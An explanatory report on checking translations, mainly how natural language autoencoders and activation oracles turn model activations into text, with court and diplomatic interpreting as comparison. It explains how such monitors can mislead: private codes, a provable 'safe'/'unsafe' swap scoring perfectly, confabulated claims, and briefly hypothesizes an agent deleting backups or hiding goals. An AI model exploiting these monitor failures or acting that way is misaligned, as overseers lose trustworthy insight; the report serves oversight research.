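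Brislin ran into this problem in 1970. In one of the Guam tests, readers had to give eight facts from an essay on child rearing, some working from the translations and others from the back-translations. The number of wrong answers from the translations barely correlated (0.15) with the number of errors bilingual readers had found in those translations. Brislin suspected that the questions may have been too easy to separate good translations from bad ones.

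Each way of choosing the questions has a weakness. Questions based on the summary can catch additions and distortions, but they won't cover a legal note that the summary leaves out. Questions based on the source can catch such omissions, but someone has to read the source first, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. A model can read the source and write the questions instead, but it may miss the same note that the summarizer skipped.

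Random sampling avoids that bias but often misses rare facts. If only one of a trace's 500 passages mentions the legal note, questions about 20 randomly chosen passages have a 4% chance of covering it.

An auditor's most promising option is probably a standing list of questions written before anyone has seen the trace, such as "Did the agent guess about anything it couldn't undo?" and "Did it see an instruction and decide not to follow it?" Somebody still has to answer them from the full trace, though, and a model reading a very long log may miss the relevant note and answer no.

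When a model answers the questions, it may rely on general knowledge, so it helps to ask each question once without any text and discard those it still gets right. If the same model answers from both texts, it may also misread both in the same way. Suppose the trace and the summary both say that the agent "cleaned up" the backups, meaning it deleted them, but the model takes this to mean that it tidied them. The two answers will agree, as *intoxicado* and "intoxicated" do, even though both are wrong. Having a person answer some of the questions from the source would catch some of these cases.

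The method does require a source that somebody can read. For activations, which nobody can read, researchers have gone back to the round trip.

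## Turning a model's internal states into text and back

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method for grading an English description of an activation by translating it back into an activation. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress data and then rebuild it. In an NLA, the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English. One model, the *verbalizer*, writes the text, and another, the *reconstructor*, turns it back into an activation without seeing the original.

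An advantage of this method is that nobody needs to be able to read the source, because comparing two lists of numbers only takes arithmetic. Brislin's researchers used the comparison to find mistakes, which people then corrected. An NLA uses it to train both models, which gradually learn to make the reconstructed numbers match the originals more closely. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt (the Redwood researcher from the Hugging Face investigation) proposed a similar design in 2023, and a researcher named Chalnev independently built one at about the same time as Anthropic.

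### How the two halves work

An NLA starts from three copies of the model under study. One copy stays unchanged and supplies activations as it processes ordinary text. For their main tests on Claude, the researchers took the activations from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. They scale every activation to a length of 1 before using it.

The second copy becomes the verbalizer. The researchers prompt it to describe a vector, which is a list of numbers. A model normally receives each token of a prompt as a vector, and at one point in this prompt the researchers insert the activation instead. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, totaling less than 500 tokens. It isn't given the text that the original model was processing, so anything it gets right about that text must come from the activation or a good guess.

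The researchers turn the third copy into the reconstructor by removing every layer after the one the activation came from. The reconstructor takes the verbalizer's text as input, and a final learned step converts its internal state at the last token into a proposed activation.

### Scoring the round trip

Training tries to minimize the average squared distance between the original activation, *h*, and the reconstructed one, *ĥ*:

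loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

To calculate the squared distance, subtract one list from the other, square each difference and add up the results. The loss is hard to interpret on its own, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a round-trip score called the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance)

The variance is the average squared distance between the activations and their mean. A reconstructor that always output the mean activation, regardless of the text, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

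Suppose each of a toy model's activations consists of two numbers. English text produces (0.8, 0.6) and French text produces (0.8, −0.6), equally often. The mean is (0.8, 0), each activation lies 0.6 away from it, and the variance is 0.6² = 0.36. The verbalizer writes either "The text is in English" or "The text is in French." The reconstructor turns these sentences into (0.8, 0.3) and (0.8, −0.3), so it is off by 0.3 each time, and the mean squared error is 0.3² = 0.09.

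FVE = 1 − 0.09 ÷ 0.36 = 0.75

The 0.8 doesn't count toward the reconstructor's score, because the mean already contains it. A score of 0.75 may also make the reconstruction sound closer to the original than it is. Because the formula squares the errors, the reconstruction is still half as far from the original as the mean was.

Suppose the verbalizer calls all English text French and all French text English, and the reconstructor has learned to convert each label into the right activation. The reconstructions are the same and the FVE is still 0.75, but the reader is wrong every time. "Blue" and "green", or two different strings of gibberish, would work just as well as labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

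Brislin worried about bad habits that two translators happened to share. An NLA's two halves train together, and training reinforces any shared habit that improves the score. *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, the description of one pair that Anthropic's researchers released, says the pair can measure how much of an activation the text captured. More precisely, the pair measures how much its own reconstructor can recover from the text.

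### Training

Something other than the score therefore has to keep the text readable, mostly preparation before the main training begins. An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received an activation from a later layer in place of a token. In early experiments without any preparation, some NLAs produced increasingly garbled text while their FVE rose, which meant their two halves were communicating better through text no person could read.

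The researchers fixed this with a *warm start*. They cut off snippets of text at random points and recorded the activation at the last token of each. They then gave the same snippets to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked it for the four or five features most important to a language model for predicting what comes next. One snippet, about arrests at the Korean court in 1519, breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary lists the unfinished word "Joseon", the formal historical style, and the account of a cabinet meeting that should follow. The verbalizer learned to produce such summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

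These summaries are guesses, because Claude had the text but not the activation. Its prompt told it to focus on what the model "must be 'thinking about'". The researchers acknowledge that this brings unknown biases into the NLA, and that they didn't study them carefully. They mostly used ordinary documents instead of chats, reasoning that Claude would have less to speculate about without an assistant whose motives it could interpret. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings lasts through all the later training, and some of Claude's assumptions about what models think could last as well.

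In the main stage, the NLA trains without summaries. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries things out and is rewarded for what works. In the versions for openly available models, it writes several explanations of the same activation, and the reconstructor converts each one back into an activation. Explanations that lead to a smaller error earn a higher reward, and the verbalizer becomes more likely to write text like them. The reconstructor learns by regression. It receives the same explanations, with the original activations as the right answers, and its settings are adjusted slightly to reduce the squared error. Each training step updates both the verbalizer and the reconstructor.

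A KL-divergence penalty also helps to keep the text readable. Such penalties usually compare the model in training with a reference version, often the one it started from, and reduce the reward when the two would choose very different words. After a warm start on readable summaries, the penalty reduces the reward for garbled text, but it may not reduce the reward for a false statement written in the usual style.

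The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The score rose roughly with the logarithm of training steps, so each doubling of the steps raised it by about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

As the score rose, the writing got steadily worse. When the researchers removed a logarithm from the formula for the verbalizer's reward, training became slower, but the text was much better written and more coherent at the same FVE. The researchers describe these experiments as informal, but the results suggest that two NLAs with equal scores can produce text that differs a lot in how easy it is to read.

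### Testing for a private code

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the text became more informative with training, using five tests in which they could predict what an activation should contain. Results improved for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though sometimes only slightly, as when the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A model that could read the original text would probably do very well on all five, so the tests are mainly useful for comparing stages of training.

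The researchers also looked for a private code, meaning wording that carries information between the two halves but doesn't mean what a reader thinks it means. They altered the verbalizer's text, gave it to the reconstructor and measured how much the FVE fell. These changes would destroy information hidden in unusual word choices or in the order of the points. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its bullet points and translating it into French all caused only small drops, and the drops didn't grow during training.

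This is good evidence against a code in the wording, but weaker evidence that the words mean what they appear to mean. A paraphrase or translation keeps a sentence's meaning even when the sentence is false. In the toy example with swapped labels, "The text is in French" would become *Le texte est en français*. A reconstructor that also reads French could still convert this into the activation for English text, and the FVE would hardly change.

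Two other alterations, rewriting the text to make it coherent and compressing it to two or three sentences, lowered the score substantially, possibly more so late in training. The researchers expected a loss because both alterations remove information, and they don't consider it clear evidence of a code. Still, the coherent version leaves out contradictory claims, which a human reader would have good reason to distrust. If removing those claims makes the reconstruction worse, the reconstructor may be getting information from passages that only confuse a person.

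### Which claims hold up

The verbalizer often makes false claims about the text that the original model was processing. To find out which claims deserve more trust, the researchers ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out the checkable claims, judged whether each was true, and sorted them by how specific they were. Haiku sometimes put claims in the wrong category, so the results show general tendencies better than exact rates.

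Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. For a text on Korean history, "content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records" is a claim about the theme, an alleged quotation from the text is a detail, and the name of a historical figure falls between the two. Most false claims were at least related to the text. For example, the verbalizer mentioned a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, when the text was about Korean historical records but didn't mention that one. Such an error fits the text so well that it is harder to notice than a white jacket in a poem about a rabbit.

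Claims that recurred were also more likely to be true. The researchers ran the NLA separately on each document's last ten tokens and counted how often a claim about the final token had already appeared in the explanations of the earlier ones. An invented detail is less likely to recur than something the activations contain. But repeated claims don't confirm one another independently, as claims from ten different interpreters might, because the same verbalizer produced all ten explanations from activations that probably had much in common. It could have misread them all in the same way.

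The researchers then tested whether the reconstructor could help separate true claims from false ones. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim hurt it more than deleting an unrelated one. This makes sense, because even the wrong chronicle points the reconstructor toward Korean history. But the results varied so much from case to case that the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

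The NLA's rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while its FVE rose, although one might have expected the verbalizer to learn to replace useless fabrications with something more helpful.

All of these tests concern claims that the researchers could check against a text. It is still unclear whether the same rules of thumb work for claims about a model's plans or suspicions, which are what an auditor wants to know about, but the developers apply them there too. Anthropic advises reading NLA text for its themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

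Lin and Chanin (2026) face the same difficulty in a post for Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can try NLAs for Gemma and Meta's Llama 3.3. They warn users about confabulation and ask outside researchers to help create reliable tests that are hard to game.

### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* also reads activations, but it answers questions about them instead of writing a general description. A researcher might ask which language the input was in, or whether the activations represent the input as a possible test. This helps researchers who already know what to look for, because an NLA's description may not mention it.

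Oracles learn from examples whose answers the researchers already know. In one training set, a user tells a chatbot to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response. The researchers take activations from the rest of the conversation and ask the oracle how the chatbot engages the user. They know from the instruction that the right answer is that it presents paradoxes involving quantum mechanics. Unlike NLA training, this method rewards correct answers directly. But it only works for questions that researchers can answer some other way, and an oracle has to generalize from those to questions about a model's hidden motives.

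An oracle also has no step that turns its answer back into an activation, so it has no equivalent of the FVE. A short answer such as "Yes" or "Russian" would be far too little to reconstruct an activation from anyway, because an activation contains much more than the answer to one question.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think an unprompted statement is stronger evidence than an answer. If someone asks an oracle whether the model believes the user is Russian, the question suggests an answer. An NLA that mentions Russian unprompted had no such hint, although its warm start already made some statements more likely than others.

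The researchers built their own oracles, and simply rewording a question moved the oracles' scores by as much as 10% in either direction. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently answered that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" because it is "sticky" in their minds, which had nothing to do with the conversation. The researchers point out that these oracles learned to answer questions from a single, narrow set of examples, so better ones may well exist.

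Oracles that started from verbalizers did better than oracles made directly from Claude, so the verbalizers had apparently learned something general about reading activations. More reinforcement learning didn't reliably help, though, and a verbalizer that had gone through only the warm start sometimes made a better oracle than one with further training. A much simpler method, in which the model first learns to reproduce the words just before an activation, was often about as good and needed less computing power. But after a lot of this training, some models in one test tried to reproduce the earlier words instead of answering the question.

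### Using these tools at Anthropic

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them, mostly to find hypotheses that it could then test in other ways. The computation NLAs require limits how much of a conversation they can cover. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining one activation at every position in a 10,000-token transcript produces about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, and METR's transcripts from the Hugging Face incident were often far longer. Auditors therefore have to choose which passages to examine. They may also need AI agents to search or summarize the explanations, which adds another intermediary between the activation and the reader.

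Simpler tools can output single words instead of sentences. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small collection of patterns in Claude's activations, each corresponding to a single word. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved way to read these patterns, using one fixed linear calculation at each layer. A method like this can't make up a quotation, because it doesn't write sentences. It can still produce spurious words, though the improved version filters some out. The reader also has to work out what a word means in context. "Rabbit" might be a rhyme the model is planning or an animal it has just read about.

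In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted toward near-term safety work, such as monitoring models for misaligned behavior that they don't put into words. The team considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. It also uses interpretability to investigate incidents such as cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, where it matters what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

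## Why a good round-trip score does not make the text true

Anthropic considers an NLA explanation good if the reconstructor can accurately rebuild the activation from it. In the summer of 2026, researchers trained an NLA that did nearly as well as a normal one by this standard, although more than 99% of its claims were implausible.

They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and the training code that Anthropic's team released. Apart from using fewer documents, they changed only the guesses that Claude writes for the warm start. They wanted to know whether later training would correct bad guesses.

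### Two tests with Carthage

In the simplest test, the researchers ended each of Claude's guesses with a line adapted from the Roman senator Cato: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." They chose an opinion that nobody holds today because, if they had picked Christianity or Chinese nationalism, a critic could have replied that Qwen really did lean that way. After the warm start, the verbalizer added the sentence to every explanation, but it had stopped completely by about an eighth of the way through the main training.

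The researchers then made the nonsense harder to remove by asking Claude to work a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves. One guess compared the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 training steps, 9% of the verbalizer's explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps only 0.6% did. At the end, 2 explanations in 1,000 mentioned it, one of them in a reference to Carthage College, and neither expressed any affection.

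The likely reason is that each explanation could have at most 150 tokens, and words about Carthage gave the reconstructor no information about the particular activation. The verbalizer earned more reward by using those tokens for words that varied with the activation. Training can therefore remove some of the biases that Claude's guesses introduce, but only if they don't help the reconstructor, and a false statement may help it a great deal.

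### Starting from false descriptions

In the main experiment, the researchers told Claude to work out what a model would attend to and then write something related but false. One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art. Claude wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Claude didn't manage to make everything false, though, and almost always quoted the end of the text correctly.

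After training, the researchers ran this NLA and a normal one on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations into claims and checked each claim against the text.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after the main training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after the main training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

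The researchers wrote "plausible" instead of "true" because nobody knows what an activation encodes. The false start barely lowered the NLA's final score, but its claims were about ten times less likely to be plausible. The normal NLA also lost almost two-thirds of its plausible claims while its score rose. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) takes the experiment as evidence that training for reconstruction doesn't by itself select explanations that readers can take at face value.

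The researchers suggest two possible reasons why a reconstructor can do so well with text that is almost entirely wrong. One is that a few correct words may be enough. An NLA explanation for this model usually has three paragraphs, and the last one, about the final token, matters far more to the reconstruction than the others. When the researchers trained another NLA using only the last paragraph of each of Claude's guesses, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

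The false statements may instead follow a pattern. If Claude tends to describe Latin American crafts as Portuguese, for example, the reconstructor can learn to read "Portuguese crafts" as Latin American ones. A person reading the text would have no way of knowing this.

The experiment was limited to one small, fairly old model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's version used. The normal NLA was also poor, so matching its score is less impressive than matching a good one. Nobody has reported trying a false start on a model the size of Claude Opus.

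### Changing one claim at a time

Anthropic's researchers had deleted claims from explanations to find out which ones affected the reconstruction. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, made a smaller change, replacing one claim at a time with a false alternative and keeping the rest of the text the same. If the explanation mentions a hotel in Leeds, the altered version might put the hotel in Bristol. Dingeto then runs the reconstructor on both versions. If the reconstruction from the altered version is noticeably worse, it depended on that claim, and Dingeto calls the claim *grounded*.

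Dingeto measures how closely the reconstruction points in the same direction as the original activation, and adjusts for chance:

score = (similarity − chance similarity) ÷ (1 − chance similarity)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction matches the original activation no better than it matches an unrelated one, and 1 means a perfect match. The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 on ordinary web text. Yet of 1,517 specific claims in its explanations, only 2.1%, or about 32, were grounded, meaning that changing them lowered the score by more than 0.05. The figure was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10.

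Dingeto presents the 2% as a lower bound, because the method misses some real dependence. In a control test with a topic that the activation did encode, the method recovered the topic only 28% of the time. Repetition could be one reason, since changing one mention of the hotel being in Leeds may have little effect if another sentence also implies it. The figure also doesn't mean that 98% of the claims were false, since a claim can be true without affecting the score.

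The edits themselves can distort the result. The first model Dingeto tried as an editor often rewrote the words around a claim as well as the claim itself, and only 68% of its edits were valid. The extra changes made about seven times as many claims look grounded. The published figures come from using a different model, whose edits were valid 99% of the time.

Since the specific claims contribute so little to the score, the reconstructor seems to rely on the text's general subject, or gist. Dingeto found that paraphrasing the text kept 89% of the score, while blanking out the content words left only 4%. Results from *probes*, simple classifiers fitted to activations to detect whether they carry a given piece of information, were consistent with this. After correcting for chance, probes recovered specific facts from single activations about 6% of the time and the gist about 18% of the time.

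This helps explain why NLAs confabulate. The verbalizer has to write several detailed sentences about an activation that seems to hold few details, at least in a form a simple probe can read. Choosing among its attempts doesn't help much. When Dingeto generated five explanations at a time and had a judge model select the most truthful, the share of false claims fell only from 75% to 69%.

### Private codes in invented stories

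A reconstructor can also depend on a claim that is false. This is hard to study in real text, so Dingeto trained small language models on 120,000 invented stories. Each story followed a template that gave a name, a place and an object, and later an activity and an ending. Dingeto then trained NLAs on activations recorded after the object but before the activity, when nothing in the text had yet revealed the activity or the ending.

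In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer's explanation, which scored 0.94, begins "A story about Mia at the market carrying a mirror".

| Part of the story | Truth | Explanation | Fall in score when the word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

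The only true word made almost no difference to the score. The reconstructor relied on "market", "mirror" and "paint", which are all false and belong to a private code. "Paint" is especially strange, because the model hadn't reached the activity yet. The verbalizer may have used that place in the sentence to pass on information about something else.

Such codes appeared in all five of Dingeto's runs with standard training. To expose them, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never trained on the pair's text. In the parts of the story with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, but their share should have fallen too if the new reconstructor were simply worse at reconstruction.

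This makes the test more like ordinary back-translation, where the second translator hasn't trained with the first. It can also catch codes that survive paraphrasing, which the test that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used might miss.

Codes probably develop easily in this setup because each part of the invented stories has at most 20 possible values and the models are tiny. Large NLAs may not have similar codes. As a remedy, Dingeto proposes retraining the model under study so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations.

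### Swapping "safe" and "unsafe"

Denamganaï proved that no score, however high, can rule out a private code. Suppose an NLA describes activations from an agent that is about to run a command. We change the verbalizer to write "unsafe" wherever it would have written "safe", and vice versa, and we change the reconstructor to reverse the swap before doing anything else.

| Command | Original text | Text after the swap | Text after the reconstructor reverses the swap |
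|---|---|---|---|
| Lists some files | "The command is safe." | "The command is unsafe." | "The command is safe." |
| Deletes the backups | "The command is unsafe." | "The command is safe." | "The command is unsafe." |

The reconstructor ends up with the same words as before, so it produces the same activations. But a person who reads the text in the third column would stop the harmless command and let the agent delete the backups.

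The proof covers any relabelling that someone can reverse, including one that replaces every text with a different text. Call the verbalizer V, the reconstructor R, the activation *h* and the relabelling *s*. The new verbalizer writes *s*(V(*h*)), and the new reconstructor applies the reverse, *s*⁻¹, before reading:

R(*s*⁻¹(*s*(V(*h*)))) = R(V(*h*))

The two relabellings cancel out, so the FVE, Dingeto's measure and any other score that depends only on the original activation and its reconstruction stay the same.

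Denamganaï also proved that someone who takes the swapped text at face value will do exactly as well as someone who gets the original text but understands "safe" as "unsafe". The text's usefulness therefore depends on whether its words mean the same thing to the reader as they do in the NLA's usage, which the score can't measure. If the relabelling is random, the text is no more useful to the reader than a text about something else.

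The proof shows that a misleading NLA with a perfect score is possible, but not that training is likely to produce one. Denamganaï accepts that scores and readability might still be correlated in the NLAs people actually train. A complete swap of "safe" and "unsafe" seems unlikely after a warm start in ordinary English, because both halves would have to change how they use the words at the same time. But this argument depends heavily on the warm start, and the NLA that began with false descriptions kept making false claims while its score rose.

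### Picking the true account from a line-up

Denamganaï then tested how much the explanations from two released NLAs help a reader. A model reads a conversation between a user and a chatbot and writes a short, true account of one aspect of it, such as the topic or what the user asked for. It then writes up to eight false versions of that account, each with one or two claims changed, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". A judge, another AI model, has to pick the true account using only an NLA's explanation of one activation from near the end of the conversation.

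The judge's score is the share of rivals that the true account beats, with ties counting as half, so pure guessing gives 0.5. But a line-up can give itself away. All the rivals are edited versions of one account, and a judge may be able to spot the original without any evidence. To measure this, Denamganaï repeated the test with an explanation from the wrong conversation. For Qwen2.5-7B, the judge scored 0.563 with the wrong explanation and 0.615 with the right one. The gain is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the right explanation covers:

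gain = (0.615 − 0.563) ÷ (1 − 0.563) ≈ 12%

For Google's Gemma-3-12B, the gain was 26%. When the judge read the conversation instead of the explanations, the gain was almost 100%. Denamganaï also reworded the true accounts so that the judge couldn't benefit from wording they shared with the competing accounts. The gains from the explanations hardly changed, at 12.5% for Qwen and 25% for Gemma, while the gain from reading the conversation fell to 92%.

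The explanations did much better on an easier test, in which the false accounts came from other conversations. The judge scored 0.857 on this test with Qwen's explanations. Most of the methods Denamganaï tried, including some that read the activation directly, gained between 58% and 74%. In this report's opening courtroom example, a reader with such a rendering could tell that the testimony was about a car, but would often be unsure whether the car was blue or black.

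Private codes don't seem to be the main reason. Denamganaï used the reconstructors themselves as judges, by having them turn both the explanation and each account into activations and comparing the results. Gemma's reconstructor, which had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, did as well on Qwen's explanations as Qwen's own reconstructor did. On Gemma's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor did 12 percentage points better than Qwen's when the accounts kept their original wording, so Gemma's verbalizer and reconstructor may share some patterns that other reconstructors miss. But neither NLA's explanations helped much to tell true accounts from close rivals.

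Denamganaï conjectures that training does not require the verbalizer to rule anything out. It rewards text from which one activation can be reconstructed, and an explanation can meet that requirement without settling whether the user asked about trademarks or copyright. Some of the details may also be missing from the activation, since a probe applied directly to it gained only 17%, and 5% after rewording. However, in a separate test of whether a hint had caused a model's answer, a probe found the information in the activation, while judges reading the explanations recovered little of it.

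The comparison with the full conversation is somewhat unfair to the NLA. Denamganaï kept only rivals that a model reading the conversation had already rejected, so a judge with the same conversation was bound to do well. One activation may also contain too little information to summarize a whole conversation. Anthropic's researchers usually read explanations from many positions, and a judge who could do the same might gain more. But other ways of turning that one activation into text did no better overall. An activation oracle prompted with "Describe this text" gave the judge a gain of 19% for Gemma, and a list of the words that the activation most strongly promoted gave at most 7%. The oracle might have done better with more specific questions.

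### Identifying a state and explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a round trip tests whether the text identifies the right activation for the reconstructor, when an auditor needs to find out what that activation does in the model. The paper compares this to a witness who doesn't know what a suspect did that night but can describe him well enough for the police to find him.

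For example, an NLA might produce an explanation that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words identifies the state and may be all that the reconstructor needs. The part about softening bad news describes what the state is for. If the list is enough, someone could delete the stated purpose, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without lowering the score much.

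Statements about purpose can affect the reconstruction. When Anthropic's researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in an explanation, the reconstructed activation changed enough to alter the model's behavior. Šekrst and Geld accept this but argue that the score depends only on how close the reconstruction is to the original activation. A false statement of purpose therefore scores as well as a true one if both produce the same reconstruction.

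They interpret Anthropic's deletion test in the same way. If the score measured truth, they argue, deleting a false but related claim shouldn't have hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false and unrelated one. The result makes more sense if the score rewards text about roughly the right topic.

A good round-trip score doesn't prove that NLA text about purposes is true. If the verbalizer has correctly learned to associate certain activations with softening bad news, its text may often be right, but the score would be much the same if it had learned the wrong association. This doesn't show that such text is usually wrong.

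### What the developers' advice answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree with much of this criticism and advise relying on themes and recurring claims instead of single details. Their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 also did far better than the small ones. Of its claims about themes, 64% were right, compared with 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about details.

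The higher accuracy didn't come with a higher score. The Opus NLA had an FVE of 0.61, compared with 0.70 for the normal Qwen NLA in the false-start experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the Opus NLA had a lower FVE throughout training than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, but did best on four of their five tests of how informative the text was. They warn that differences between the models make this comparison hard to interpret. Still, someone choosing between these NLAs by score alone might well have picked a less informative one.

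Reading for themes is a good answer to Dingeto's 2% because that figure concerns specific claims. If the score depends mainly on the gist, readers should pay attention to the gist. This approach also fits the line-up results, where explanations were good at showing which conversation they came from but poor on details. Denamganaï cites a test by Blank and colleagues that found a similar pattern on a larger Qwen model. The NLA explanations included much of what the researchers were looking for, but nearly every one also contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted.

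Even the NLA with the false start often got the general subject right. Given a passage about strength training, it wrote about a book on exercises for rehabilitation. There was no book, but a reader would still have known that the passage was about exercise.

The advice to trust recurring themes doesn't help detect a consistent private code. If an NLA always wrote "safe" for "unsafe", the word would recur at every token and look like a reliable theme. An independent reconstructor would be a better check, but it could share the mistake if it had learned from similar guesses by Claude.

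The higher accuracy on Opus does not answer Šekrst and Geld's objection either. The 64% covers themes in the text, such as Korean history, while an auditor may be looking for themes in the model's thinking, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld agree with Anthropic that important findings should be confirmed by other methods. But when a model that people already use has a hidden goal, there may be nothing independent to compare the explanation with, so they argue that this advice is least useful where people need it most.

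They propose three changes to how people use NLA text. Researchers should test a sample of its claims about what states do by altering those states and watching the model's behavior. Reports should put the words that identify a state and the words that explain it in separate fields, so that readers know which part the score supports. And people should assume that the claims they can't check are wrong at least as often as the claims they can.

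Under the last rule, we would assume that at least 36% of the Opus NLA's thematic claims about the model's motives are wrong until another test supports them. The true error rate could be lower if motives are easier to read than subject matter, but nobody has measured it.

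## Second interpreters and second AI systems as checks

Someone who understands both languages can notice an interpreter's mistake as soon as it happens, without translating anything back. Courts and diplomats therefore often put a second interpreter in the room. How many mistakes this person catches depends on their skill, who hired them, and what they think the job is.

### Teammates, check interpreters and each side's own interpreter

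Court interpreters in the United States recommend working in pairs for most hearings that may last more than half an hour. *Team Interpreting in Court-Related Proceedings*, a position paper from the National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators, explains that the two interpreters swap roles every 20 to 30 minutes, because tired interpreters make more mistakes and get worse at noticing them. While a witness testifies, the one who isn't speaking looks up terms, writes down names and numbers, and listens for errors. That interpreter reports any error immediately so the speaking interpreter can correct it on the record. Both are responsible for the result, so neither has much reason to hide a mistake from the other.

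A *check interpreter*, often hired by one party, listens to the official interpreter and objects to errors, but doesn't share the work. Janis Palma, a Spanish interpreter, complains in NAJIT's *When Your “Check Interpreter” Becomes Your “Team Interpreter”* (2019) that check interpreters are there to find fault. When the check interpreter at a deposition about an electrical accident was a friend, Palma asked her to sit close by and help. Palma, who comes from Puerto Rico, was translating "energy" as *energía*. Her friend whispered *corriente*, which turned out to suit this witness better.

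The witness probably got a better interpretation as a result. But a lawyer who wanted an independent check may have got a less independent one, since it is awkward to object to a translation after suggesting some of the words.

In diplomacy, each side normally brings its own interpreter because the two sides may want different things from the translation. *Witkoff uses Kremlin translators in meetings with Putin, NBC reports* (Fenbert, 2025) describes an NBC News report that Steve Witkoff, President Trump's envoy, relied on the Kremlin's interpreters in his meetings with Vladimir Putin instead of bringing his own. Witkoff speaks no Russian, and a Western official told NBC that if the Russians spoke to each other in Russian, he wouldn't know what they were saying. The White House replied that he followed all security protocols, but that doesn't settle whether he could tell if the interpreting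 was accurate.

Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia who speaks Russian, told NBC that he had heard Kremlin and American interpreters at the same meeting and that "the language is never the same". NAJIT advises against giving five defendants five separate interpreters, partly because each defendant would hear a slightly different version. Two good interpreters will often choose different words, so a difference doesn't prove that either is biased, and somebody has to work out which differences matter.

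If a party doesn't bring its own interpreter to a negotiation, it is hard to make up for that afterwards. The Program on Negotiation's *Dear Negotiation Coach* discusses the "asymmetry risk" of relying on the other side's interpreter. In it, one interpreter explains that nobody else could read her shorthand, and that she would be unlikely to remember what people said even days later because she concentrates on language rather than content.

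A second listener from the same side can also catch misunderstandings unrelated to translation. After meeting Putin in August 2025, Witkoff told European leaders that Russia had offered to withdraw from two partly occupied regions of Ukraine. He took this back a day later. The Kyiv Independent's *Witkoff misunderstood Putin's Ukraine land swap offer* (2025), which summarizes reporting by Reuters, doesn't attribute the mistake to an interpreter, but mentions that Witkoff had gone without a State Department notetaker. A colleague in the room could have compared notes with him before he called the Europeans.

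A good performance can also win over listeners who have no way to check it. The Russian state broadcaster RT en Español reported in *El inesperado protagonista de la cumbre en Moscú* (2026) that in November 2026 Witkoff called Putin's interpreter, Alexei Sadykov, a legend. One admirer on social media praised Sadykov for banging on the table with almost threatening firmness. An American listener who did not know Russian would have had to guess how much of that force was in Putin's words.

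### Three levels of interpreters in Tokyo

From 1946 to 1948, judges from 11 Allied countries tried 28 Japanese wartime leaders in Tokyo. *Sociopolitical Aspects of Interpreting at the International Military Tribunal* (Takeda, 2007) describes how the court checked its interpreters. Japanese nationals interpreted between English and Japanese. Four Japanese Americans, called monitors, listened and interrupted with corrections. A three-member Language Arbitration Board settled disputes. The tribunal, the prosecution and the defense each appointed one member, and the tribunal's member, called the language arbiter, announced the decisions.

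In *Interpretation at the Tokyo War Crimes Tribunal*, Watanabe explains that the Allies would have preferred not to use Japanese interpreters, but they couldn't find enough competent people of their own. The American army had already had this problem in Manila, where three officers it had picked to interpret at a war crimes trial refused to take the oath because their spoken Japanese wasn't good enough.

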